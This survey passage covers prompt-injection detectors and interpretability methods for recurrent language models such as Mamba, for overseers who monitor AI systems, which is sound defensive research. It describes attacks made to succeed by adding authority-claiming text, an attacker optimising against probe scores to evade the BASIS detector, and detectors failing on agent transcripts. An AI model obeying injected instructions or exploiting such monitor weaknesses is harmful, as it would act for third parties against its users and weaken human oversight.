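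On a new prompt, each of these heads gets a *focus score*. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the released code calculates it a little differently from the original paper:

$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(\text{instruction})}{A(\text{instruction}) + A(\text{data})}$$

A is the total attention weight that the last token gives to each part of the prompt. A head that puts 0.3 on the instruction, 0.1 on the data and the rest on formatting tokens has a focus of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The detector averages the focus over the chosen heads and flags the prompt when that average is low.

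One reason to expect this score to be related to obedience is that a Transformer can follow an injected instruction only if its attention heads carry information about that instruction to the position where the response begins. Hung and colleagues also compared several types of attack and found that the more successful types drew more attention away from the task instruction.

That evidence is only a correlation between types of attack. A model might also attend heavily to a suspicious passage to refuse its instructions, and the attention weights alone would look much the same as if it had obeyed.

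### Five detectors on the same attacks

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared Attention Tracker with four methods that read the residual stream. Papers on such methods usually call these values "hidden states", which has nothing to do with the recurrent state of a Mamba layer. The four methods were:

- *PIShield*, a probe at the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
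- The *exposure probe* of Dong and colleagues, trained to detect whether the latest tool result contains an injection.
- A *role probe*, which measures how far the external text resembles a trusted system message inside the model.
- The *Jacobian lens*, which translates internal values into words that the model may be about to use.

The two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, each received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. All of these consisted of a trusted task followed by a block marked as external content. GPT-5.6-luna judged every response twice under different instructions, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response visibly followed the injected instruction. Quoting, translating or refusing the injection did not count. Qwen obeyed 800 of the attacks and Gemma obeyed 569.

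None of the detectors was trained on these outcomes. The results are given as *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | Qwen: all attacks | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: all attacks | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
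| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker did best on successful attacks with both models, although the exposure probe had the best overall score on Qwen and PIShield had the best on Gemma. On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield had almost identical overall scores, but PIShield was stronger on failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily represent a blatant injection as an injection and therefore easily reject it. If so, a probe for the presence of an injection would give its highest scores to the attacks least likely to succeed.

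The table also shows roughly how much worse detection is without attention weights. The exposure probe, the best of the other methods on successful attacks, ranked a harmless prompt above a successful attack 12.7% of the time on Qwen, against 5.1% for Attention Tracker. On Gemma the figures were 14.5% and 11.3%. Gupta and Tembey did not set thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show how many harmless prompts each detector would block in use.

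These numbers warrant caution. The study covers two fairly small models and a single prompt format, which separates task from data more clearly than most agents do. Both authors work at Operant AI, a security company. They also had to adapt the methods. For example, they trained the exposure probe on agent transcripts but applied it to single prompts, so its scores partly measure how well it transfers.

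To get more successful attacks, the researchers rewrote some that had failed, usually by adding text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, and replaced the originals with the versions that worked. The rewritten attacks make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma and none of the failed ones, so a detector could have separated the two groups partly by reacting to the added text. On Qwen, only 53 of the 800 successful attacks were rewritten. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about the same there as on Gemma, so the rewriting probably doesn't explain most of it.

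### Predicting obedience directly

Gupta and Tembey compared successful attacks with harmless prompts. Qin and colleagues asked a harder question, whether a detector can distinguish attacks that a model will obey from those it will ignore. Their method, BASIS, uses two probes. They trained the first on clean and attacked prompts to detect whether an injection is present, and the second only on attacked prompts, labeled by whether the model followed the injection. BASIS rejects a prompt only if both probes give it a high score.

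The researchers tested it on six Transformers with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four tasks. The first probe detected injections perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC fell to 0.707 when predicting which attacks would succeed. The second probe predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.953, ranging from 0.919 for translation to 0.982 for sentiment classification.

On sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B, BASIS rejected at most 12.4% of the attacks that the model would have resisted, while Attention Tracker rejected all of them. Across task instructions, at most 3.8% of all attacks got past BASIS and succeeded. In one setting, an attacker who could see the probe scores and optimise against them raised that share from 0.6% to 24%.

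Attention Tracker's results are hard to interpret as a measure of obedience. In the BASIS tests, it separated attacked prompts from clean ones perfectly, even though many of the attacks failed, while in Gupta and Tembey's tests it gave many failed attacks low scores. The BASIS attacks mostly followed a few fixed templates, which may have drawn attention whether or not the model obeyed. A fall in the focus score therefore seems to indicate that a model is using the injected text, which is necessary for obedience but not sufficient.

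BASIS takes one number per attention head as input, the focus ratio given above, and its probes learn how much each head should count. For Qwen3-8B, the presence probe uses about 10 heads, while the obedience probe typically uses 100 to 300, with both positive and negative weights. BASIS does not read the residual stream, so it has no input on a model without attention weights, such as Mamba. Qin and colleagues did not test it on a hybrid.

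### Getting the weights out of the software

Fast attention code does not keep the attention weights, so Gupta and Tembey had to run Attention Tracker with slower code that does. Kawasaki and Lee found that at 2,048 tokens, the slower code raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB, while a classifier on the residual stream needed 2.2 GB.

The memory needed to store full attention patterns grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 32,768 tokens, an ordinary length for an agent, the extra 7.9 GB would become about 2,000 GB if the software kept every pattern. But Attention Tracker and BASIS use only the last token's attention weights. For each head at 2,048 tokens, that is 2,048 numbers out of about four million. Code that calculated only these weights would avoid nearly all of the extra memory use, but Kawasaki and Lee leave writing it to future work.

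Recurrent layers have no row of attention weights, so a detector that relies on attention can use only ten of the forty layers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Attention Tracker found 19 usable heads in those ten layers and still scored 0.949 on successful attacks, higher than on Gemma, where it could use all 30 layers. A few attention layers can evidently be enough to detect these attacks, at least in short prompts.

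### Probes on the residual stream

Every language model has a residual stream, so the other four methods in the comparison could in principle run on Mamba. The exposure probe has the most evidence behind it. Dong and colleagues collected up to about 61,000 transcripts for each of eight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks such as banking and travel booking. They labelled a turn positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the model obeyed it. They applied a linear probe to the residual stream just before the model began its response.

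The probes were trained on 8 combinations of task environment, attack type and agent instruction, and tested on 16 in which all three were new. AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the eight models. Four of these (Kimi K3 and three sizes of Qwen3.5) are hybrids, and their scores fall in the same range as the Transformers' scores, so the method evidently does not need attention in every layer.

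The result for Qwen3.5-9B is more directly relevant to models without any attention. The probe worked best at layer 2 of 32, with an AUROC of 0.934. If the layers are arranged as in Qwen3.6, where three recurrent layers come before the first attention layer, then only recurrent layers had moved information between tokens by that point, and they alone carried enough of it to the last position for the probe to reach that score. But a signal this early may reflect the style of an injected instruction more than its meaning.

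Exposure means only that an injected instruction was present. Dong and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed, and these reached 0.825 to 0.891 on new data, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure. The scores for attack success are not comparable with the 0.953 of BASIS, because BASIS predicts the response to a single prompt, while these probes had to predict the outcome of a whole task that might run for several more turns. Nobody seems to have trained both kinds of probe on the same attacks, which would show how much the attention weights contribute.

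A probe that detects whether an injection is present can still be useful if the operator responds with something milder than blocking. Dong and colleagues used their probe to insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On the hardest AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model's success rate on clean tasks fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. When a remedy reduces performance on clean tasks so little, the operator has less need to know in advance which injections the model would obey.

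Role probes may come closer to measuring obedience. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters to read whether a passage appears to be the system's words, the user's, the model's own or a tool's. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the injected text looked least like the user's words inside the model, and 70% of the time when it looked most like them. Ye and colleagues leave open whether the probes would work as a detector. Gupta and Tembey's adapted version scored 0.822 and 0.802 on successful attacks.

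### What the probes have learned

A probe can score well for the wrong reason. If the injected texts in its training data are longer than the clean ones, the probe can learn to tell them apart by length. Gupta and Tembey cite two studies of this problem. Fomin showed that probes can rely on which dataset a prompt came from, and that their performance drops substantially on a dataset left out of training. Li and colleagues showed that length, position or visual appearance could explain a probe's high score.

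Kawasaki and Lee found a similar failure when they trained each classifier on the last layer's residual stream with one dataset and tested it on three others. The average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.87 to 0.99 on new examples from the datasets the classifiers were trained on. Across datasets, Attention Tracker averaged 0.75 and the researchers' own attention-based classifier, AttnDA, averaged 0.79. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that attention weights carry less information about particular words, so a classifier has less opportunity to memorise them.

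Small training sets may partly explain the low figure. One of the four datasets had only 51 examples, and a residual stream has thousands of entries to fit. Dong and colleagues found that the gap between performance on training data and on new settings shrank as they added examples. Their Qwen3-8B probe reached 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks without retraining. But the exposure probe scored only 0.683 overall on Gemma in Gupta and Tembey's test, so a large training set does not guarantee that a probe will work on a different kind of prompt.

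Attention-based detectors have a transfer problem too. Hung and colleagues chose their heads once, on synthetic sentences, and expected them to work everywhere. Kawasaki and Lee tested this on five Transformers with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters:

| Test data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA |
|---|---|---|
| deepset (short single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails to an assistant) | 0.89 | 0.84 |
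| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| AgentDojo (multi-step agent tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker did little better than guessing. AgentDojo's tool results are long and structured, and the focus scores of harmless and attacked prompts largely overlapped. Choosing the attention heads using AgentDojo data raised the average only to 0.62, while AttnDA reached 0.94 with the same data.

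The difference lies partly in which heads the two methods can use. In Qwen2-1.5B, one of the models, about 42% of the heads put a larger share of their attention on the user's instruction when an injection was present. Attention Tracker discards these heads because it uses only heads whose share falls. AttnDA gives every head a positive or negative weight, so it can use these heads too.

The AgentDojo result comes from the dataset with 51 examples, whose labels record only whether an injected instruction was present. If the models ignored many of those instructions, a detector that responds mainly to obedience would have scored badly even if it detected obedience accurately. Even so, an operator could not rely on attention heads chosen using short synthetic sentences to protect an agent.

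### What exists for state-space models

No published study appears to test whether any detector can identify when a pure state-space model has obeyed an injected instruction. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes the effect of prompt injection on such models as largely unexplored.

The nearest thing to a check for obeyed instructions is *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), a detector from the same researchers. It uses Mamba to read a document before another model does, and flags text that would damage the memory of a recurrent layer. A classifier examines the outputs of 26 of Mamba's 64 blocks for each token. On 2,483 résumés, some with planted text, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99.3% for whole documents. The average fell to 91.6% on kinds of planted text unlike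 those in training.

CLASP shows that Mamba's internal values can reveal hostile text without any attention weights. But it detects only whether the text is present, not whether the model obeyed it, and it covers only one type of text, which overlaps with the opening phrases of many injections. Le Mercier and colleagues note that the earlier injection defences they reviewed all target Transformers.

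Two other studies concern *jailbreaks*, in which the user, not a third party, tries to get a model to break its rules. In *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) used the internal values of a state-space model to classify 400 prompts, with an F1 score of up to 94.2%. They call the model Mamba-2, but their reference list links to the original Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) presents a detector that uses a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and no safety training. The detector classifies only the prompts, so it cannot show whether a model complied.

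The lack of suitable models may explain part of this gap. Most pure state-space models available to researchers have not been trained to follow instructions or to tell a user's words from a tool's. These models continue whatever text they receive, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether they obeyed an injected instruction.

If a state-space model did follow instructions, a probe for obedience would take fairly little effort to build. The operator would run the model on a set of attacks, label which ones it obeyed and train a probe on its residual stream. In BASIS, 100 labelled examples were enough for an AUROC above 0.95 on one task, but a probe on the residual stream has far more parameters to fit and would probably need more examples.

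A stand-in model can help detect whether a text contains an injection, but not whether another model obeyed it. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read transcripts from other models, and its probe detected injections about as well as each model's own probe. An injection is in the text whichever model reads it, so a small Transformer could screen documents for a state-space model. But whether the state-space model will obey an injection depends on the state-space model itself.

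Obedience can also be tested without access to the model's internal values. Kawasaki and Lee describe MELON, a defence by Zhu and colleagues that runs each step of an agent twice, the second time with the user's request masked. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the injected text. This works on any architecture but doubles the computation. It could miss an injection that only changes a detail of the user's request, such as the recipient of a payment, because the agent may not make any payment when the request is masked.

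## Rebuilding a token-to-token matrix inside Mamba

Attention Tracker and BASIS need attention weights, which Mamba does not compute. But the calculation that attributed 7.2 of the 10.8 to "Anna" in the first example of a recurrent layer works for every pair of tokens. The results form a table, or matrix, with the same shape as an attention pattern, and researchers call its entries *implicit attention*. Some of them conclude that state-space models have attention. If they are right, tools built for Transformers should work on these models too.

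### Writing out the recurrence

Starting from a state of zero, the update gives for three tokens

$$s_1 = B_1x_1,\qquad s_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2,\qquad s_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3$$

Multiplying the last state by C_3 gives the third output as a weighted sum of the three inputs. For a text of any length,

$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} M_{tj}\,x_j, \qquad M_{tj} = C_t\,A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j$$

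B_j is how strongly the layer stored token j, the product of the A terms is the fraction that remained at token t, and C_t sets how the layer reads the state at token t. A token's weight on itself is just C_t B_t.

Suppose A_2 is 0.5, A_3 is 0.9, C_3 is 1, and B is 1, 0.4 and 1 for the three tokens. In the third output, the first token has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45 and the second has a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The second row of the table shows what happens if A_3 is 0.05.

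| A_3 | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 1 |

The layer computes A_3 from the third token, so a single token can nearly erase everything before it. But it cannot change the ratio between the first two tokens' weights, which is 5 to 4 in both rows, because the state is one number in which the two are already mixed. A real Mamba channel has several numbers in its state, usually 16, with different decays, and C_t can combine them differently at each token. This gives the layer some choice over which earlier tokens to draw on, but much less than an attention head, because the head compares its query with every stored key separately.

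### The same calculation for Gated DeltaNet

In Gated DeltaNet each write also removes old content, which makes the weights a little more complicated. Expanding the bracket in its update gives

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026), a paper on fast code for such layers, gives the output as the query q_t multiplied by the state. The weight of an earlier value v_j in that output is therefore

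$$M_{tj} = q_t^\top\,\bigl[\alpha_t(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top)\bigr]\cdots\bigl[\alpha_{j+1}(I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top)\bigr]\,\beta_j k_j$$

Suppose token j stores a value under a key k of length one, and the next token writes under the same key. Ignoring decay, the first bracket applied to k turns it into (1 − β)k. If β is 1, the result is zero and stays zero after every later bracket, so the old value has a weight of zero in all later outputs, whatever the query. In the earlier example, where the value 4 replaced 10 under one key, the weights on 10 and 4 are 0 and 1. The Mamba-2 layer in that example had weights of 0.9 and 1, so it stored 0.9 × 10 + 4 = 13.

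The old weight rarely reaches zero. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Gated DeltaNet computes β with a sigmoid, which stays below 1, so a write with β at 0.95 leaves 5% of the old weight. If another write under a partly overlapping key comes between the old write and the new one, it can also move some of the old content to where the new one does not remove it.

Overlapping keys can also produce negative weights. If a layer stores a value under the key (1, 0), then writes at full strength under (0.71, 0.71), a query of (0, 1) gives the first value a weight of −0.5, even though the query is orthogonal to the first key.

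### How implicit attention differs from an attention pattern

Unlike attention weights, implicit attention weights are not shares of a whole. The rows in the table above add up to 1.81 and 1.045 rather than 1. Dividing each row by its sum would turn the entries into shares, but it would hide that the third token had erased most of the past. If a row has negative entries, its sum can even be close to zero, and dividing by it would inflate the entries.

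Negative entries also make averages hard to interpret. If one channel gives a token a weight of 0.6 and another gives it −0.6, the average is zero even though both channels used the token. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026), a method for video models, addresses the same problem across layers, where a low total can mean either that no layer contributed evidence at that position or that several layers' contributions cancelled out. It compares the size of the total with the sum of the absolute contributions and reduces the score where the two differ.

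Mamba also has far more matrices to inspect than a transformer. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) compares two small image models, one with 384 channels per Mamba layer and one with 3 heads per attention layer. Each channel's matrix is the sum of 16 matrices, one for each number in the channel's state. Counting these separately, a Mamba layer has about 2,000 times as many matrices as an attention layer. The paper puts the general difference at three orders of magnitude.

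Nobody can look through that many, so most methods average or combine them. Mamba-2 is easier to inspect because all channels in a head share one decay and therefore one matrix. Nemotron 3 Super, with 128 heads in each of 40 Mamba-2 layers, would still have 5,120 matrices alongside its 256 attention patterns.

The derivation covers only the state update, but a Mamba layer has other parts. Before the update, the layer applies the short convolution and then a nonlinear function called SiLU. After the update, it multiplies the output by a *gate* computed from the current token. If the gate is zero, even a token with a large implicit attention weight contributes nothing.

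Leaving out the convolution can also hide why a token gets a large weight. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines trained Mamba models that had to recall values from lists of key-value pairs. The convolution kept each value in place and shifted each key one token later, to the value's position. When a key came up again, the layer matched it with the shifted key and returned the value. The basic matrix would show a large weight on the value, but not that the key before it had caused the match.

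### Hidden attention

Ali and colleagues adapted three Transformer tools to these matrices. *Raw attention* averages them over channels and layers. *Attention rollout* averages them over the channels of each layer and adds the identity matrix to represent the residual stream. It then multiplies the results across layers to estimate how information travels through the whole model. *Mamba-Attribution* also multiplies each layer's matrix by gradients, so its scores depend on which answer the user wants to explain.

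Their main tests used images from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. They masked between 10% and 90% of each image, starting with the parts a method ranked highest, and measured the model's average accuracy. A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly. They then repeated the test starting with the lowest-ranked parts, when a good ranking should keep accuracy high. Mamba's raw attention and rollout did better than their Transformer counterparts in the first test, but all three Mamba methods did worse in the second. The team suggests that the Mamba model may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and warns against using these scores to judge which architecture is more explainable.

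The small language test used a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared it with BERT, an early Transformer. Ali and colleagues found that Mamba-Attribution did about as well as the Transformer method, or occasionally better. But a single word such as "worst" can settle the sentiment of a review, so the test is little evidence of whether the method can trace a fact through a long document.

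They also compared pictures of the matrices from Mamba and Pythia, a Transformer of similar size, and found them alike. In both, links between distant tokens appeared mainly in deeper layers. To draw the pictures, they took the absolute values of Mamba's weights and rescaled them, which removes two of the main differences from ordinary attention.

Their paper also offers a proof of a stronger claim, that one Mamba channel can express every function that one attention head can. The proof leaves out the softmax, on the grounds that it only normalises the weights. But the softmax lets a head put nearly all its weight on one token out of thousands, and Waleffe and colleagues found that pure state-space models are weak at looking up one item among many.

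### Adding the convolution and the gate

Later in 2024 the same three researchers included the missing parts. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write the whole layer as a product of matrices:

$$H = G\,M\,Z\,F$$

F is the convolution, M is the basic matrix from above, and G is the gate. Z represents SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, a factor between 0 and 1. These factors are known once the model has read the text, so Z treats them as constants. The Mamba-2 version adds a matrix for a normalisation step. Wolf and colleagues derive similar products for Griffin and RWKV, two other families of recurrent models.

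The fuller matrix did much better in the masking tests. The figures are the model's average accuracy on ImageNet, in percent.

| Test and method | Basic Mamba matrix | With convolution and gate | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked parts first (lower is better) | | | |
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Lowest-ranked parts first (higher is better) | | | |
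| Raw attention | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

To see which parts mattered, Wolf and colleagues measured how well the highlighted region overlapped with the object in the picture. The overlap was 62.5% for the full matrix, 55.8% without the gate and 50.6% without the convolution. Removing SiLU made almost no difference. The state update alone scored 53.2%, so adding the gate without the convolution slightly reduced the overlap. These figures measure agreement with a human outline of the object, so even a perfectly accurate map would score poorly if the model recognised boats by the water around them.

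The gains on language were smaller. Wolf and colleagues tested Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. When they restored hidden words in order of importance, the smaller model scored 0.915 with the basic matrix and 0.934 with the full one, and the larger model scored 0.918 and 0.939. When they deleted the least important words first, the error in the model's output was lower with the full matrix than with the basic one, by 10% on the smaller model and 13% on the larger. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so it is hard to tell whether 0.934 is good or almost any order of words would score close to it.

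The researchers also used the scores to improve prompts with AMPLIFY, a method that takes words an attribution method rates as important and adds them to the worked examples in a prompt. On Snarks, a test of recognising sarcasm, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 53.1% with the basic matrix and to 56.2% with the full one. The scores came from a separate Mamba model with 790 million parameters, so the result shows that the chosen words are useful but doesn't show that the larger model had relied on them.

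### Following one token's contribution

With both kinds of matrix, the user still has one matrix per channel. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) combines the channels before reducing anything to a single number. It calculates the vector that token j adds to the layer's output at token i, after the gate and the final projection into the residual stream. The simplest score is the length of that vector. This gives one matrix per layer, and contributions from different channels add up or cancel as they do in the model.

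SiLU makes it hard to divide the output among tokens, because the convolution first adds up several tokens and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens each contribute 1, SiLU of the total is 1.76, while SiLU of each separately is 0.73, or 1.46 together. LaTIM uses the separate values, so its result is only approximate. Wolf and colleagues would hold the sigmoid factor at its value for the total, 0.88, and credit each token with 0.88, which adds up to the full 1.76. Neither choice is simply correct, because LaTIM credits a token with what it would have produced alone, while the other method divides up what the tokens produced together.

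In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, Pitorro and Treviso found that the error of their approximation grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. When they retrained the model without this SiLU, the error fell to zero and translation quality hardly changed (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard scale). A developer could therefore make the layer easier to decompose with little loss in performance, at least in a model of this size.

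All the tests used language. In the first, models with 13 million parameters had to repeat a string of 50 tokens. Each copied token should draw on the same token in the original, or on one next to it, so the correct matrix has a diagonal band. On Mamba-2, LaTIM's scores separated the band from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the basic matrix. On the original Mamba, the two AUROCs were closer, at 0.88 and 0.84.

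The second test was translation from German and French into English, where a word should draw mainly on the word it translates. On a set of German sentences with reference alignments, the 370-million version of the original Mamba gave the following error rates (lower is better):

| Method | Alignment error | Layers used |
|---|---|---|
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.44 | Best single layer |
| *MambaLRP* | 0.47 | All |
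| LaTIM, traced to the final prediction | 0.69 | All |
| Basic matrix | 0.85 | Best single layer |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.87 | Best single layer |

LaTIM's best result depends on choosing the layer that most closely fits the known alignments. An overseer who doesn't know the alignments cannot choose a layer this way, and the version of LaTIM that combines all layers did clearly worse than *MambaLRP*. Pitorro and Treviso did not test Wolf and colleagues' fuller matrix, so it's unclear how much of LaTIM's improvement over the basic matrix comes from including the convolution and the gate.

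LaTIM was more informative about a mistake. Pitorro and Treviso hid several numbers, each with a name, in a long text and asked Mamba-2 for one of them. In one case, the model was asked for the number for "itchy-obligation" but gave the one for "determined-consignment", which came earlier. LaTIM's table showed consistently larger contributions from the first name, which suggested that the model was biased toward it. A separate measurement of accuracy across 1,000 texts supported this explanation. With two numbers in the text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 81.7% of the time when asked for the first and 43.6% when asked for the second. Pitorro and Treviso warn that people may mistake such partial tables for a full account of the model's reasoning.

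### Passing relevance backwards

*MambaLRP* passes a prediction's score, or relevance, back to the input words without building a matrix. It requires the total relevance entering a layer from above to equal the total leaving it below, a property called *conservation*. If a layer inflates the total, some words get credit for an effect that did not occur.

The simplest way to pass relevance back is to multiply each input by its gradient. In Mamba this violates conservation in three places:

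1. *SiLU.* For an input of 2 the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18. The extra 0.42 comes from the change in SiLU's own sigmoid factor.
2. *The state update.* A, B and C depend on the input, so the gradient adds terms for how a change in the token would change them.
3. *The gate.* It multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If they are 3x and 2x, the output at x = 1 is 6, but gradient times input gives 12.

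*MambaLRP* fixes this problem by treating SiLU's sigmoid factor and the values of A, B and C as constants during the backward pass. It also treats half of the gated output as constant, which undoes the doubling. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass. Small errors remain because the network adds bias terms, which are constants that belong to no input word.

The researchers tested it on four text-classification datasets with Mamba models of 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and on ImageNet. They removed words or image patches in order, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and took the difference between the two average outputs. A random ranking should score about zero. The text columns below are for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

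| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Medical biographies | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Rollout on the basic matrix | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| Relevance propagation without the Mamba repairs | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
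| *MambaLRP* | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

This is the strongest evidence on language for any of the four methods, because it covers several datasets and model sizes and includes a random baseline. It also shows that gradient times input, which can be used without knowing the architecture, can do worse than chance on Mamba.

The result seems to conflict with the copying test of Pitorro and Treviso, where *MambaLRP* had an AUROC of only 0.40 on the original Mamba, but the two tests measure different things. The removal test checks whether removing the highlighted words changes the prediction, while the copying test checks whether the scores match a pattern that people expect to find inside one layer. The removal test is more relevant to an overseer who wants to know what an answer depended on.

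*MambaLRP* has also had some use in inspecting models. For a 130-million-parameter model trained to recognise medical occupations from biographies, gendered words made up 5.8% of the five most relevant tokens when the class was "nurse" and 0.9% when it was "surgeon". In another test, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had to find a passkey among repeated filler sentences, and the positions of the most relevant tokens matched the passkey's position at various depths in the text.

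### How much of the evidence concerns language

| Work | Recurrent layers tested | Language tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Mamba | Film reviews, 130 million parameters | ImageNet masking and object outlines |
| Wolf and colleagues | Mamba, RWKV | Film reviews, science questions, prompting; up to 2.8 billion | ImageNet masking and object outlines |
| Pitorro and Treviso | Mamba, Mamba-2 | Copying, translation, retrieval; up to 1.4 billion | None |
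| *MambaLRP* | Mamba | Four classification datasets, retrieval; up to 2.8 billion | ImageNet masking |

Many of the language tests ask for a class label or a single retrieved item. None of these papers tests whether its method can find a planted false document, as the AttnTrace team did for Transformers, so the methods' accuracy on that task is unknown. Work on images and video has continued, with READ for video in October 2026 and *MambaLIFT* (2026) for the image model VMamba in November. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares model explanations with where people look, says there are still few thorough studies on explaining Mamba.

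### What an overseer can conclude

For one layer and one text, multiplying the matrix M by the inputs to the state update gives exactly the layer's output before the gate. But A, B and C also depend on the text, and M treats them as fixed.

The three-token example shows how much this can hide. Suppose the inputs are 10, 10 and 1, and A_3 is 0.05. The output is 0.25 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.45, and the matrix attributes 1 of that to the third token. If that token were replaced with a neutral one whose input is 0 and whose A_3 is 0.9, the output would be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Compared with the neutral token, the third token lowered the output by 6.65, but the matrix shows it raising the output by 1.

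The recorded values of A show an overseer where the layer discarded earlier content. If A drops to 0.05 at one token, most of the earlier content in that channel was lost there. The values don't explain why A was so low, because A depends on the residual stream at that token, and earlier layers have already added information from other words to it. For the same reason, a token with a weight of zero may still have had an influence by changing what the layer kept from other tokens.

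*MambaLRP* has the same gap, since it holds A, B and C constant. Letting relevance flow through these parameters lowered its score on film reviews from 1.98 to 0.58 for the 130-million-parameter model, and on ImageNet from 4.72 to 0.14. This probably doesn't mean that the parameters are unimportant, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and can poorly predict the effect of removing a token that wipes the state.

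*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to close the gap by comparing two complete runs. The second run replaces the words under study with an end-of-text token and keeps the answer fixed. The method then divides the change in the answer's log-probability among those words, tracing it back through the keys, queries, values and both gates of Gated DeltaNet. In a case like the one above, such a method can attribute to the third token the effect of what it erased. When two factors of a product change together, dividing the effect between them requires a convention, and the method uses a reasonable one, averaging over the order in which they could have changed.

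They tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B with 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The only other method they ran on this model was FlashTrace, which also traces long answers to their sources. On nine of the tasks, masking the words that DeltaTrace ranked highest reduced the answer's probability faster than masking those that FlashTrace ranked highest. On 48 HotpotQA questions, the 30% of the text that DeltaTrace ranked highest contained all the necessary facts 95.8% of the time, against 58.3% for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Qwen3.5-9B also has attention layers, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a purely recurrent model.

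Trędowicz and colleagues point out that their decomposition is exact within a layer but gives only a first-order estimate of the effect on the prediction, because later layers transform the output of earlier ones. In their video model, a typical layer changed the residual stream by 24% of its length and the first layer changed it by 97%, so these later transformations are not small.

Implicit attention is therefore best suited to narrowing down a search. An overseer can use it to pick out a few passages, then remove each from the prompt to see whether the answer changes. Picking out the passages requires only one row of each matrix, for the token where the answer begins, whereas storing the full matrices takes memory that grows with the square of the text's length. READ obtains the equivalent for video in a single forward pass.

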